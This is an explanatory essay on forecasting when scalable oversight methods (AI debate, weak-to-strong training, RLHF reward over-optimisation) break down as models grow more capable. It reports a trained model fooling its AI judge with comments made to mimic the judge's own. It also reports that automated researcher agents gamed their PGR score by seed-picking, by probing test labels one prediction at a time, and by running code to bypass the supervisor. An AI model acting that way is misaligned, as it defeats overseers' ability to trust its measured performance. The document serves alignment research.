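In the usual debate experiment, two copies of the same strong model argue in writing for opposite answers to a question, and after a few rounds a weaker judge picks an answer. Suppose the question is whether a patient with kidney disease can take a certain painkiller. One copy argues that the liver breaks the drug down, so the kidneys don't matter. The other replies that the liver turns the drug into something only the kidneys can remove. A lay judge who wouldn't have thought of this now knows what the answer depends on. The method assumes that it is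 harder to defend a lie than to refute one.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge may question it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares consultancy to a person deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer. But experimenters usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always accepts its answer is right only 50% of the time. Most chatbots are right more often than that, so consultancy is easy to beat. Open consultancy is a fairer comparison because the model argues for the answer it would choose, so a judge who always accepts that answer reaches the deference baseline.

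### The measurements a gap curve needs

To draw a gap curve for debate, a developer needs the judge's accuracy with and without the debate, for several judges and several debaters. Let $q_0$ be the judge's accuracy beforehand, $r$ the share of wrong first answers that the debate corrects, and $s$ the share of right first answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the debate is

$$q = q_0 + (1-q_0)r - q_0 s,$$

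so debate helps only while $q_0 < r/(r+s)$. This is the sandwiching calculation with the judge's own first answer in place of the model's. Of two judges who follow a debate equally well, one may therefore gain from it and the other lose, depending on how accurate they were beforehand.

The developer has to vary the debaters too. An experimenter can widen the gap with a weaker judge or a stronger debater, but when people are the judges, the gap grows because the debaters improve. A very weak model may fail as a judge because it can't follow a long argument, and that failure is little evidence of how people would cope with better arguments. Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout, so their results can't show how well people would judge debates as the debater improves.

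### Missing information and missing ability

The best-known success for debate involved judges who lacked information. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024), judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a tool marked which quotations were genuine. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and AI judges' accuracy from 48% to 76%. With consultancy, human judges reached only 78% and AI judges 54%. More persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate.

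These results are limited evidence about a growing capability gap. Khan and colleagues describe their AI judges as otherwise as capable as the debaters, so the gap in ability was roughly zero. A genuine quotation can settle a question for any judge who understands it, but a quotation from a proof doesn't help a judge who can't follow the proof. The gap created by hiding a story also doesn't widen by itself as models improve, because the story stays the same.

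Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate with and without information hidden from the judge, using four AI judges and nine sets of questions. When the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, judges were more accurate with debate than when answering alone, but not more accurate than judges who had read the article. On mathematics, logic and other questions with nothing hidden, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone. Debate still beat consultancy on every set. Stronger debaters raised judges' accuracy, but less than in Khan's experiments.

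A developer should therefore leave hidden-text results off a gap curve, or plot them separately. Otherwise debate will seem to work across large gaps in ability when it has only given the judge missing facts.

### Debates in which the judge sees everything

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal hid nothing from the judge. A stronger model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its solution. The same model then agreed or disagreed as a critic, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The researchers compared this with open consultancy, which has no critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores poorly.

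| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Gain from debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 7.3 to 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The first three pairs worked on programs and the last two on puzzles. The range for the first pair comes from two versions of the judge's instructions. The gains in the second and third rows are not clearly different from zero.

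The judge gained from a critic in the three pairs where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equal at this, and the judges checked solutions less when they had a critic. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the solution itself in 82% of cases without a critic and 31% with one. The difference in solve rates doesn't predict the gain. It is 8.5 points for the first pair and 8.7 for the second, yet only the first pair clearly benefited. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as the researchers say, but a developer could measure the critic's advantage over the judge and plot the gain against it as well as against the ECI gap.

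In the pairs that gained, the critic reduced $f$, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved, by 7 to 10 points and hardly changed $t$, the share of right ones it approved. Rebuttals made no measurable difference. The developer can therefore use a single critique per solution, which makes it practical to test many pairs.

In the three successful pairs, though, judges who saw the critic scored within 3 points of the critic itself. A developer could have dropped the judge, accepted the critic's verdicts and done about as well. The judges did check the solutions, but nobody had trained these critics to mislead, so the experiment can't show that checking would protect judges from a critic that tried to mislead them.

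A low starting accuracy can also make debate look useful when it isn't. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used 620 expert-level questions on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. Averaged over all conditions, weak AI judges scored 19.6% alone and 49.2% after a debate. This 30-point gain only brought them to about the 50% they would have scored by tossing a coin between the two proposed answers, so debate had narrowed down the options without helping them choose. Judges who read the two models' separate arguments, with no exchange between the models, scored 57.0%.

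Jiang and colleagues propose a different protocol, in which the two models look for the point they disagree about and may change their minds. It averaged 62.1%. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the stronger models, they also compared judges of different strengths. Their protocol beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but lost to it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. The ranking of judges is unreliable, since on one set of 126 questions GPT-4o-mini ranked below Gemma-3-4B by only two correct answers. The two losses are also small enough that they could be due to chance. Still, they are a reason not to choose an oversight method for human experts because it worked best with very weak judges.

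The new protocol's accuracy hardly depends on the judge, because the two models nearly always end up agreeing. GPT-4o-mini accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607 cases. A curve of accuracy against the judge's capability would therefore be nearly flat, but only because the judge rarely has to choose between two answers. The protocol assumes that both models are honest. If they agreed on a false answer, this judge would almost certainly accept it. Always accepting the better model's original answer would have scored 64.6%, slightly more than the protocol, though a judge would have to know which model was better.

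### Debaters trained against the judge

Training can teach debaters what persuades a particular judge, so results with untrained debaters may place the breaking point too high. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. RLAIF is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was a weaker model and stayed the same throughout.

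When the judge marked solutions without a debate, the model learned to fool it, for example by adding comments written to look like the judge's own. The researchers then also trained the same model as a critic, rewarding it when the judge rejected a solution. With the critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and the model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic. Training with an answer key instead of the judge reached 77.3%.

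The researchers also weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting it to fewer than 50 words. This made its verdicts less reliable and lowered the model's accuracy, but letting the model rebut the critic recovered most of the lost accuracy. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training even though they added nothing in the untrained debates. The critic also needed a word limit, because in early trials without one it wrote at great length and won almost every time.

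The team suspects that how fast the judge's reliability falls during training matters more than its starting level. If so, a developer plotting a gap curve should measure each judge several times during training and record the word limit with each result. The judge and debaters in this experiment had similar designs and training data, so human judges might fail in other ways.

### People and AI judges on the same debates

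Carro and colleagues tested people and AI models on the same set of debates. The topics were ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules. In the main human experiment, 92 people each judged one debate. Beforehand, 54 chose the false statement. Debate corrected 19 of these and misled 4 of the 38 who had been right, so $r$ was 0.35 and $s$ was 0.11. Consultancy didn't improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

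At those rates, debate helps only judges who start below 77% accuracy, and most of the AI judges started well above that. The last column below shows how each judge's accuracy would have changed if debate had corrected and misled that judge at the same rates as it did people.

| Judge | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (points) | Change at people's rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3 | 57.6 | +16.3 | +16.3 |
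| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | −24.8 | +2.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8 | 90.4 | +5.6 | −3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 78.9 | −6.3 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | −1.5 | −4.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | −0.5 | −6.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | +3.0 | −7.3 |

Four of the five larger models did better than expected from people's rates, so their small gains and losses are weak evidence that they judge debates worse than people do. Gemma-3-4B is an exception because it started below 77% and still lost 25 points. The comparison is rough because the human $s$ is based on four people, and because a judge who knows the answer is presumably harder to mislead than one who guessed it.

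Carro and colleagues also lowered the AI judges' starting accuracy to about 50% by instructing them to hold true or false beliefs about each topic. The five larger models' accuracy then changed by between −1.5 and +9.9 points, while people's rates would predict a gain of about 11. This suggests that AI judges do respond less to debate than people. But the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if given strong reasons, so some may have kept false beliefs because they were following the first instruction.

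People's gains from debate don't establish that they can oversee a more capable model either. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and these participants lacked basic facts about the topics. Their gain may come partly from receiving missing information, as in Khan's experiment, although nobody hid a text from them. It is weak evidence of whether they could judge a long proof or a complicated program.

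Whether a forecast places the human breaking point too low or too high depends on the developer's criterion. If debate must improve on the judge's first answer, Claude Sonnet 4 has already failed with this debater while people still pass, so a curve based on Sonnet would place the human breaking point too low. If judges must reach 75% accuracy after the debate, all five larger models pass and people fail, so a curve based on these models would place it too high. People's 57.6% accuracy isn't clearly better than chance, because the standard error is about 5 points. Forecasts based on AI judges also seem likely to be too high for code, where an AI judge can trace a program that most people can't read, but the study of programs and puzzles had no human judges to test this.

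A developer who wants to use AI judges in place of people should therefore choose them by how they respond to debates, not by their general capability. The developer would have people and several AI models judge the same debates, then keep the models whose $q_0$, $r$ and $s$ are closest to people's. This takes more people than Carro and colleagues had, because with 54 wrong first answers the standard error of $r$ is about 6.5 points, and halving it would take about 370 people. The developer should then repeat the comparison with a stronger debater, which may mislead an AI judge more or less often than it misleads people, even if the judge matched people against the weaker debater.

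## Extrapolating from weak-to-strong training

Sandwiching and debate are meant to make an overseer's judgements more accurate. Weak-to-strong training leaves the judgements as they are and relies on the trained model becoming more accurate than the labels it learns from. Suppose a beginner in French marks 200 sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical, making many mistakes, and a native speaker studies the marks. The native speaker will probably realise that the marks are about grammar, and then mark new sentences more accurately than the beginner could. But she could also learn to predict the beginner's marks, including the mistakes.

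If models pick up what their raters are aiming at, RLHF can keep working after the raters fall below the accuracy threshold. In the medical example, the threshold is lay raters preferring the right answer in 75% of pairs. But the model trains against the reward model, not the raters. If the raters choose correctly in 70% of pairs and the reward model trained on their choices does so in 80%, a forecast based on the raters alone puts the breaking point at too low a capability level.

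### The experiment and its score

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human overseer. They trained the small model on true labels for some task and had it label a fresh set of examples. Next they trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels. Finally they trained another copy of the larger model on true labels and took its score as the ceiling, the best that the larger model can do on the task. The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three scores:

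$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S-W}{C-W},$$

where $W$ is the weak supervisor's accuracy, $S$ the student's and $C$ the ceiling. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the PGR is $10/20=0.5$. A PGR of 1 means that the weak labels worked as well as true ones, and 0 means that the student is no better than its supervisor. A negative PGR means that it is worse.

A constant PGR can hide a failure. Suppose the next student has a ceiling of 95%, while the supervisor stays at 60% and the PGR at 0.5. The student scores 77.5%, which is 17.5 points below what it could do, whereas the previous student was only 10 points below. This shortfall is

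$$C-S = (1-\text{PGR})(C-W),$$

so it grows with the gap unless the PGR rises. A developer who tolerates a shortfall of 10 points needs a PGR of 0.5 for the first student and 0.71 for the second. The student's accuracy doesn't give a warning either, because it went up.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka et al., 2025) reports a similar result on medical exam questions. A supervisor with half a billion parameters labelled the questions for two students, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The PGR was about 0.18 for both, but the shortfall from the ceiling grew from 1.6 points for the smaller student (26.0% against 27.6%) to 8.8 points for the larger one (27.6% against 36.4%).

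The smaller student's PGR is also very imprecise, because its ceiling is only 1.9 points above the supervisor's accuracy of 25.7%. Another training method left that student 1 point below the supervisor, which gave a PGR of −0.53. With 1,000 test questions, chance alone gives the student's accuracy a standard error of about 1.4 points. The resulting standard error in PGR is 0.7 when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 1.9 points, and 0.07 when it is 20 points. A developer should therefore record the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies, and forecast either the shortfall or the student's accuracy, depending on the criterion.

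To meet the 75% criterion, the reward model needs a PGR of $(75-W)/(C-W)$. With raters at 70% and a ceiling of 95%, this is 0.2.

### What OpenAI found in 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family that spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. The models are long out of date, but the study is still the broadest of its kind. The PGR behaved differently on each of the experiment's three tasks.

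| Task | Typical PGR | With a larger student and the same supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 0.2, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, sometimes above 0.4 at small gaps | Falls |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Low throughout |

A forecaster would have expected weak-to-strong training to work better as the gap between supervisor and student grew if they had seen only the language results, and worse if they had seen only the chess results. The third task, reward modeling, is the one that matters for RLHF. A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.1 would raise the medical reward model's accuracy from 70% to 72.5%, which isn't enough.

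Some changes to the training helped a great deal, though on different tasks. On the language questions, the researchers rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers even when they contradicted the labels. This raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, but with small students it worked slightly worse than ordinary training. In chess, the researchers improved results by using models of intermediate size, each labelling examples for the next. This hardly helped on the language questions and didn't help at all with chatbot answers. In follow-up experiments by the research group EleutherAI, only a form of the confidence method showed possible signs of consistent improvement. Forecasters therefore have to name the exact training method, since changing it can alter the slope of the curve as well as its height.

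It also has to specify when training stops. At large gaps, the student's accuracy on chatbot answers often rose and then fell before the student had seen every label once, as it began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on chatbot answers and 15 on the language questions. But finding that moment requires true labels, which the developer won't have for a model that nobody can grade, so the stopping rule has to work without them.

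Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiment and people supervising superhuman models. One is that a future model will probably know very well how people judge things, whereas their student models may have had little idea of how the small model supervising them errs. Future models may therefore copy a human supervisor's mistakes more easily. It is encouraging that larger students in the experiment copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but this trend could reverse with human labels if larger models are also better at predicting people's judgments.

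The other difference is that the students had learned from text written by people, which contains human-level answers to tasks like these. A student trained on medical textbooks needs only a hint that the developer wants the textbook answer. If a later model works out something about a disease that no doctor has written down, the same hint may not get the model to report it. Both differences make the experiment easier than the real task, so a breaking point estimated from it is probably too high.

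### Where later experiments failed

More recent work supports the idea that large gaps are harder to bridge. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) describes a method for training a larger model on answers written by a smaller one. To reduce the noise in these answers, the method compares the small model before and after its own alignment training and favours the words that this training made more likely. A 7-billion-parameter student gained more from a supervisor of its own size than from one with 1.5 billion parameters. But a 7-billion student with a 3-billion supervisor also gained more than a 3-billion student with a 1.5-billion supervisor, although the ratio of sizes was slightly greater. The gain thus depends on the size of both models, and a curve drawn against the gap alone would mix the two effects. The experiment measured how often the student's answers beat a reference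 model's and had no ceiling, so there is no PGR to compare with OpenAI's.

The same experiment shows that ordinary weak-to-strong training can lower the scores of students that can already follow instructions. When the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 3-billion-parameter model's unfiltered answers, its average score fell from 35.2 to 23.4, close to the smaller model's 22.8. A Llama student fell from 26.5 to 14.1, well below its supervisor's 21.8. OpenAI's confidence method barely helped, while the contrastive method raised the two students to 52.7 and 41.6.

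Training can also fail because the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. Jeon and colleagues trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label pictures from ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs degraded in 19 ways, such as by adding noise. For 11 of the 19, the student trained on those labels did worse than its supervisor. They also tried three datasets in which the new pictures came from different places or times.

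| Pictures to label | Supervisor (%) | Student (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs, as in training | 54.9 | 66.8 | 74.5 | 0.61 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations | 43.8 | 46.8 | 94.8 | 0.06 |
| Tissue samples from a new hospital | 66.9 | 67.8 | 97.9 | 0.03 |
| Satellite images from a new period | 26.2 | 25.7 | 59.7 | −0.01 |

I have calculated the PGR from the average accuracies.

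The rows are different tasks, so not all of the difference is due to unfamiliar pictures. In a test on chatbot answers, the PGR was 0.22 when the supervisor had learned about helpfulness and had to label harmlessness, and only slightly higher, at 0.23, when it had learned about harmlessness too. But the student in the first case had three times as many labels, which may have made up for their lower quality.

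This matters for forecasts because more capable models produce outputs that are less familiar to their overseers. Lay raters may judge advice about colds fairly well but a proposal for gene therapy badly. A forecast based on the PGR measured on advice about colds would then be too optimistic.

Jeon and colleagues propose training the student with several supervisors and having it learn how much to trust each one. The student starts with the examples on which all the supervisors agree. With three supervisors, the average PGR on three unfamiliar image datasets rose from 0.02 to 0.16, so most of the gap remained. The supervisors differed only in their random starting points, and the researchers say it is unclear whether this captures the diversity of human annotators. If all the annotators share a misconception, they will agree on the wrong label, and the student will start by learning it.

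Another remedy is label refinement. The developer shows the strong model some weakly labelled examples, asks it to use them to write better labels, and trains it on the new labels. Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, prove that in their model of the problem, neither refinement nor direct training on weak labels reaches the right answer, however many examples the developer collects.

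Somerstep and colleagues assume that the strong model can already answer in several hidden ways, or concepts, and that alignment changes only how often it uses each one. Suppose a model can write about medicine like a specialist or like a lifestyle magazine, and the developer wants the specialist. Lay raters' examples imitate a specialist poorly, so the model mistakes them for magazine writing 20% of the time. About 20% of the refined labels are then in the magazine's style, and collecting more labels doesn't change that share. A procedure that corrects for the confusion reaches the right answer in theory, but they say it may not be practical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The proof also assumes that the questions are the same before and after alignment, and that the mathematical form of the answers is known. The result is a reason to expect a lasting shortfall, but it doesn't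 give the size of that shortfall for a real model.

### Theories that predict a sudden transition

A shortfall that grows steadily is fairly easy to forecast, but some theoretical work predicts that weak-to-strong training can switch from success to guessing. Wu and Sahai (2024), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, study a supervisor whose labels are barely more accurate than coin tosses. The student's accuracy approaches 100% if it gets enough of these labels, but is no better than guessing if it gets too few.

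This is possible because the student's features, the quantities it computes from each example, emphasise what determines the true label more than the supervisor's do. With enough labels, the slight agreement between labels and truth adds up, while the errors are spread thinly over many irrelevant features. The proof assumes that the features are normally distributed, that a small group of them is stronger than the rest, and that the true label depends on one feature in that group. It also assumes that the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, and that both models are linear and fit their training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights. The sharp transition appears only as the numbers of examples and features approach infinity, so the theory doesn't give how many labels a real model needs.

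In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Song and Yun (2025) drop the assumption that the student is linear and study small image classifiers. Some of their examples contain an easy clue to the label, some a hard clue and some both, along with random noise. The supervisor can't use the hard clue. Similarly, medical raters might recognise measles by the rash but be unable to read a blood test. They would correctly label patients who have both a rash and a blood test, so the model could learn which blood results go with measles and then diagnose patients without a rash.

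This works only if enough examples contain both clues. When training examples are scarce, the student memorises their noise, but it still classifies new examples almost perfectly unless the training examples are too few. When training examples are plentiful, the student corrects the supervisor's mistakes early in training, but in the paper's experiments it fell back to about the supervisor's level when trained until it fitted every label. The proof assumes that the easy clue is easier to learn for both models and that each example has far more dimensions than there are examples.

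The transition can also depend on how much the student learned in pre-training. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 154 pre-training snapshots of one 7-billion-parameter model and 317 of another. Each snapshot was trained to predict preferences about chatbot answers, using labels from a model with about 1 billion parameters. The earliest snapshots did not beat this supervisor. Later ones did, but accuracy levelled off with further pre-training.

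Their theory attributes this plateau to the supervisor's systematic bias. It assumes normally distributed data with one dominant direction, a true label that depends on a single direction, and a simple statistical method, principal component analysis, in place of the initial training. Under these assumptions, the student's squared distance from the correct solution settles at no more than

$$\frac{7\delta G}{\mu}+\frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2},$$

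where $\phi$ limits the supervisor's bias, $\delta$ is the size of the training steps, $G$ limits the noise in them, and $\mu$ measures how strongly training pulls the student towards the correct solution. Doubling $\phi$ quadruples the second term. But the formula is an upper limit on the error, so it doesn't prove that a student can't do better. The evidence for a plateau comes from the snapshots.

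None of these theories predicts that the method breaks just because the student becomes more capable. In the snapshots, more initial training turned failure into success. The method breaks when there are too few labels, when the supervisor is too biased, or when too few examples connect what the supervisor can judge with what it can't. All three problems may get worse if people use a new model for harder work, so the developer should track them as well as the model's ECI. Repeating the training with half the labels is an easy check. If the student's accuracy drops sharply, the full set may be barely large enough, and a smooth curve through past results is weak evidence that the method will keep working.

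Yao and colleagues also found a possible early indicator of how well weak-to-strong training will work. Before training a snapshot on weak labels, they tested how well a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from the snapshot's internal activity. In one set of snapshots, the classifier's performance explained about 90% of the variation in the later results, and it was a better guide than how well the snapshot predicted text. Nobody knows yet whether the relationship holds for much larger models.

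### Anthropic's automated researchers

The largest recent improvement in PGR came from AI agents. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a student with 4 billion parameters on labels from a supervisor with half a billion. The task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents worked for five more days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

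Anthropic then tried the agents' two best methods on new tasks, allowing changes to the settings but not to the methods themselves. The better one had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical report by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, explains that this second method relies heavily on the student's own judgements before training, which were much weaker on code.

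The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method estimates which of the supervisor's labels are likely to be wrong, partly from how strongly the untrained student prefers one answer to the other, and corrects them before training. The gain was 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They found that the untrained model's preferences on this data were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked it to choose A or B without letting it reason first.

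Anthropic calls this the agents' most effective method, but the technical report gives it a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model. The result also can't be converted to a PGR without a supervisor's score and a ceiling for Sonnet 4. It shows that one method didn't transfer in one quick trial, but it doesn't identify the capability level at which the method breaks.

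The way the agents worked also makes 0.97 a poor starting point for a forecast. They could submit as many attempts as they liked and see the PGR of each. If 500 methods all had a true PGR of 0.5, and each measurement had a random error of about 0.1, the best would score about 0.8 by luck. Some agents trained with many random seeds, kept the best result and built the next attempt on it. Others worked out the true labels of individual test examples by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. On code, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, which made the supervisor unnecessary. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries, but none of the researchers had predicted these tricks. The results on new tasks are better evidence because the agents hadn't optimised for them.

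Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and data they were developed on, and that ideas that fail on small models may work on larger ones, and vice versa. A PGR therefore applies only to the combination of method, supervisor, student and task it was measured on. A developer can't assume that a frontier model will match the 0.97 measured on a 4-billion-parameter student, or that it will score zero because of the failure on Sonnet 4. The developer needs to run the same method on several students of increasing capability and check on each one whether the method's preconditions, such as clear preferences before training, still hold.

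In the medical example, the developer could use real lay raters as the supervisor, which would remove the doubt about whether a small model errs as people do. The raters and the specialists would each judge the same few thousand pairs of answers. These labels can train every student, so the human work doesn't grow with the number of models. Suppose the raters are right about 70% of pairs, and three students of rising capability give these results:

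| Student | Accuracy (%) | Ceiling (%) | PGR | Shortfall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 77 | 80 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Middle | 80 | 86 | 0.63 | 6 |
| Strongest | 82 | 91 | 0.57 | 9 |

These numbers are invented. By the 75% criterion, all three reward models pass, and they are improving. If the developer instead allows a shortfall of at most 10 points, the next student will probably fail. The developer should also collect some pairs written by the strongest model available, because the raters' accuracy on older models' answers may not carry over to the answers they will have to judge next.

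## Finding the point where optimising a learned reward backfires

Even a reward model that is more accurate than its raters has errors, and training pushes the language model towards them. Suppose the reward model in the medical example has learned that raters like thorough answers. At first, training against it improves the answers, because the language model starts to mention side effects and when to see a doctor. Later the language model has nothing useful left to add, but longer answers still score higher, so it pads them with rare complications that frighten healthy people. Specialists' ratings of the answers rise and then fall while the learned reward keeps rising, which is called over-optimisation.

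A developer who watches only the learned reward won't notice when further optimisation starts to make the answers worse. Finding that point requires measuring the answers by the true standard at many stages of training, and collecting human ratings at each stage is very expensive.

### An experiment with a stand-in for people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by replacing the people with a model. They used one reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against one of the small reward models and scored the results with the gold model as often as they liked. Their models belong to the GPT-3 family and are long out of date, but researchers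 still use the experimental design and the formulas.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes $n$ answers to a question and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward. Reinforcement learning instead changes the language model so that it writes high-reward answers more often. Both change which answers come out, and the KL divergence measures by how much:

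$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right], \qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ before optimisation, $\pi(y)$ is its probability afterwards, and the average is over answers written after optimisation. The divergence is measured in nats. At 4 nats, a typical answer is about $e^4 \approx 55$ times as likely as it was before optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the divergence can be calculated from the number of samples, $n$, as $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

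Gao and colleagues found that gold reward $R$ depends on the distance $d$ in a simple way:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the reward model's errors counteract this improvement. Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The starting model has a gold reward of 0, and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation.

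The researchers settled on the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats. When they then tested it on up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, it predicted the gold reward well. They chose their reinforcement learning formula because it extrapolated better than the alternatives, but it can't be right very near the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

### Locating the peak

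The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling, the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak is at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, so the peak is where $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$.

| | Best-of-n sampling | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta\exp(\alpha/\beta-1)$ |
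| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $\exp(\alpha/\beta)$ |

For example, in best-of-n sampling with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the gold reward peaks at 1 when $d=2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats. Reaching that point takes about 147 samples per question. The gold reward is already 0.92 with 20 samples, and it falls to 0.66 with 60,000, so using about 400 times as much computing as the peak requires loses a third of the gain.

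In reinforcement learning, the peak is harder to locate because its position depends exponentially on $\alpha/\beta$. If the ratio is 3, the peak is at 55 nats. A ratio 10% lower moves it to 30 nats, and one 10% higher moves it to 99. But the curve is flat near the top, so stopping at 30 or 99 nats when the true peak is at 55 loses only about 4% or 6% of the gain.

Gao and colleagues think the gold reward declines mainly because of answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable. Random errors alone would not cause the decline. Suppose the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and that the gold reward and the noise are both normally distributed with equal variance. Selecting for high learned reward then selects partly for high noise, so the gold reward rises on average by only half a point for every point of learned reward, but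 it does not fall.

An imperfect reward model doesn't guarantee a peak in quality. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks answers correctly, so selecting the best-rated one does no harm. The paper also cites Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on cases where quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. A developer should check the shape of the curve before using either formula.

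### From optimisation pressure to capability

The peak is a breaking point in optimisation pressure, meaning how far training has moved one model from where it started. A developer can pass it with a weak model by training too long, and can undo the damage by going back to an earlier saved version. A developer can't infer from the peak alone the capability level at which RLHF stops working.

To forecast the capability level at which training will overshoot the peak, the developer has to find the peak for several models of rising capability and compare it with the amount of training that each model will get. As an invented example, suppose the peak is at 40 nats for a model with an ECI of 150 and falls by 5 nats with every 10 points of ECI. If the developer always trains to 25 nats, training starts to overshoot at an ECI of 180. If the peak stayed at 40 nats, greater capability alone would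 never cause overshooting, but training to 45 nats would. A real forecast depends on how far the peak moves, and in which direction, as the reward model, its data and the language model change.

### How the reward model and its data move the peak

Larger reward models give a later and higher peak. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew, while $\alpha$ stayed nearly the same. In best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. Even a small drop in $\beta$, from 0.25 to 0.20, moves the peak in the example above from 4 nats to 6.25, or from about 147 samples to about 1,400, if $\alpha$ stays at 1.

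More labelled comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the results, while going through the same ones four times instead of once did not. The researchers could not find a clean formula for the effect of data.

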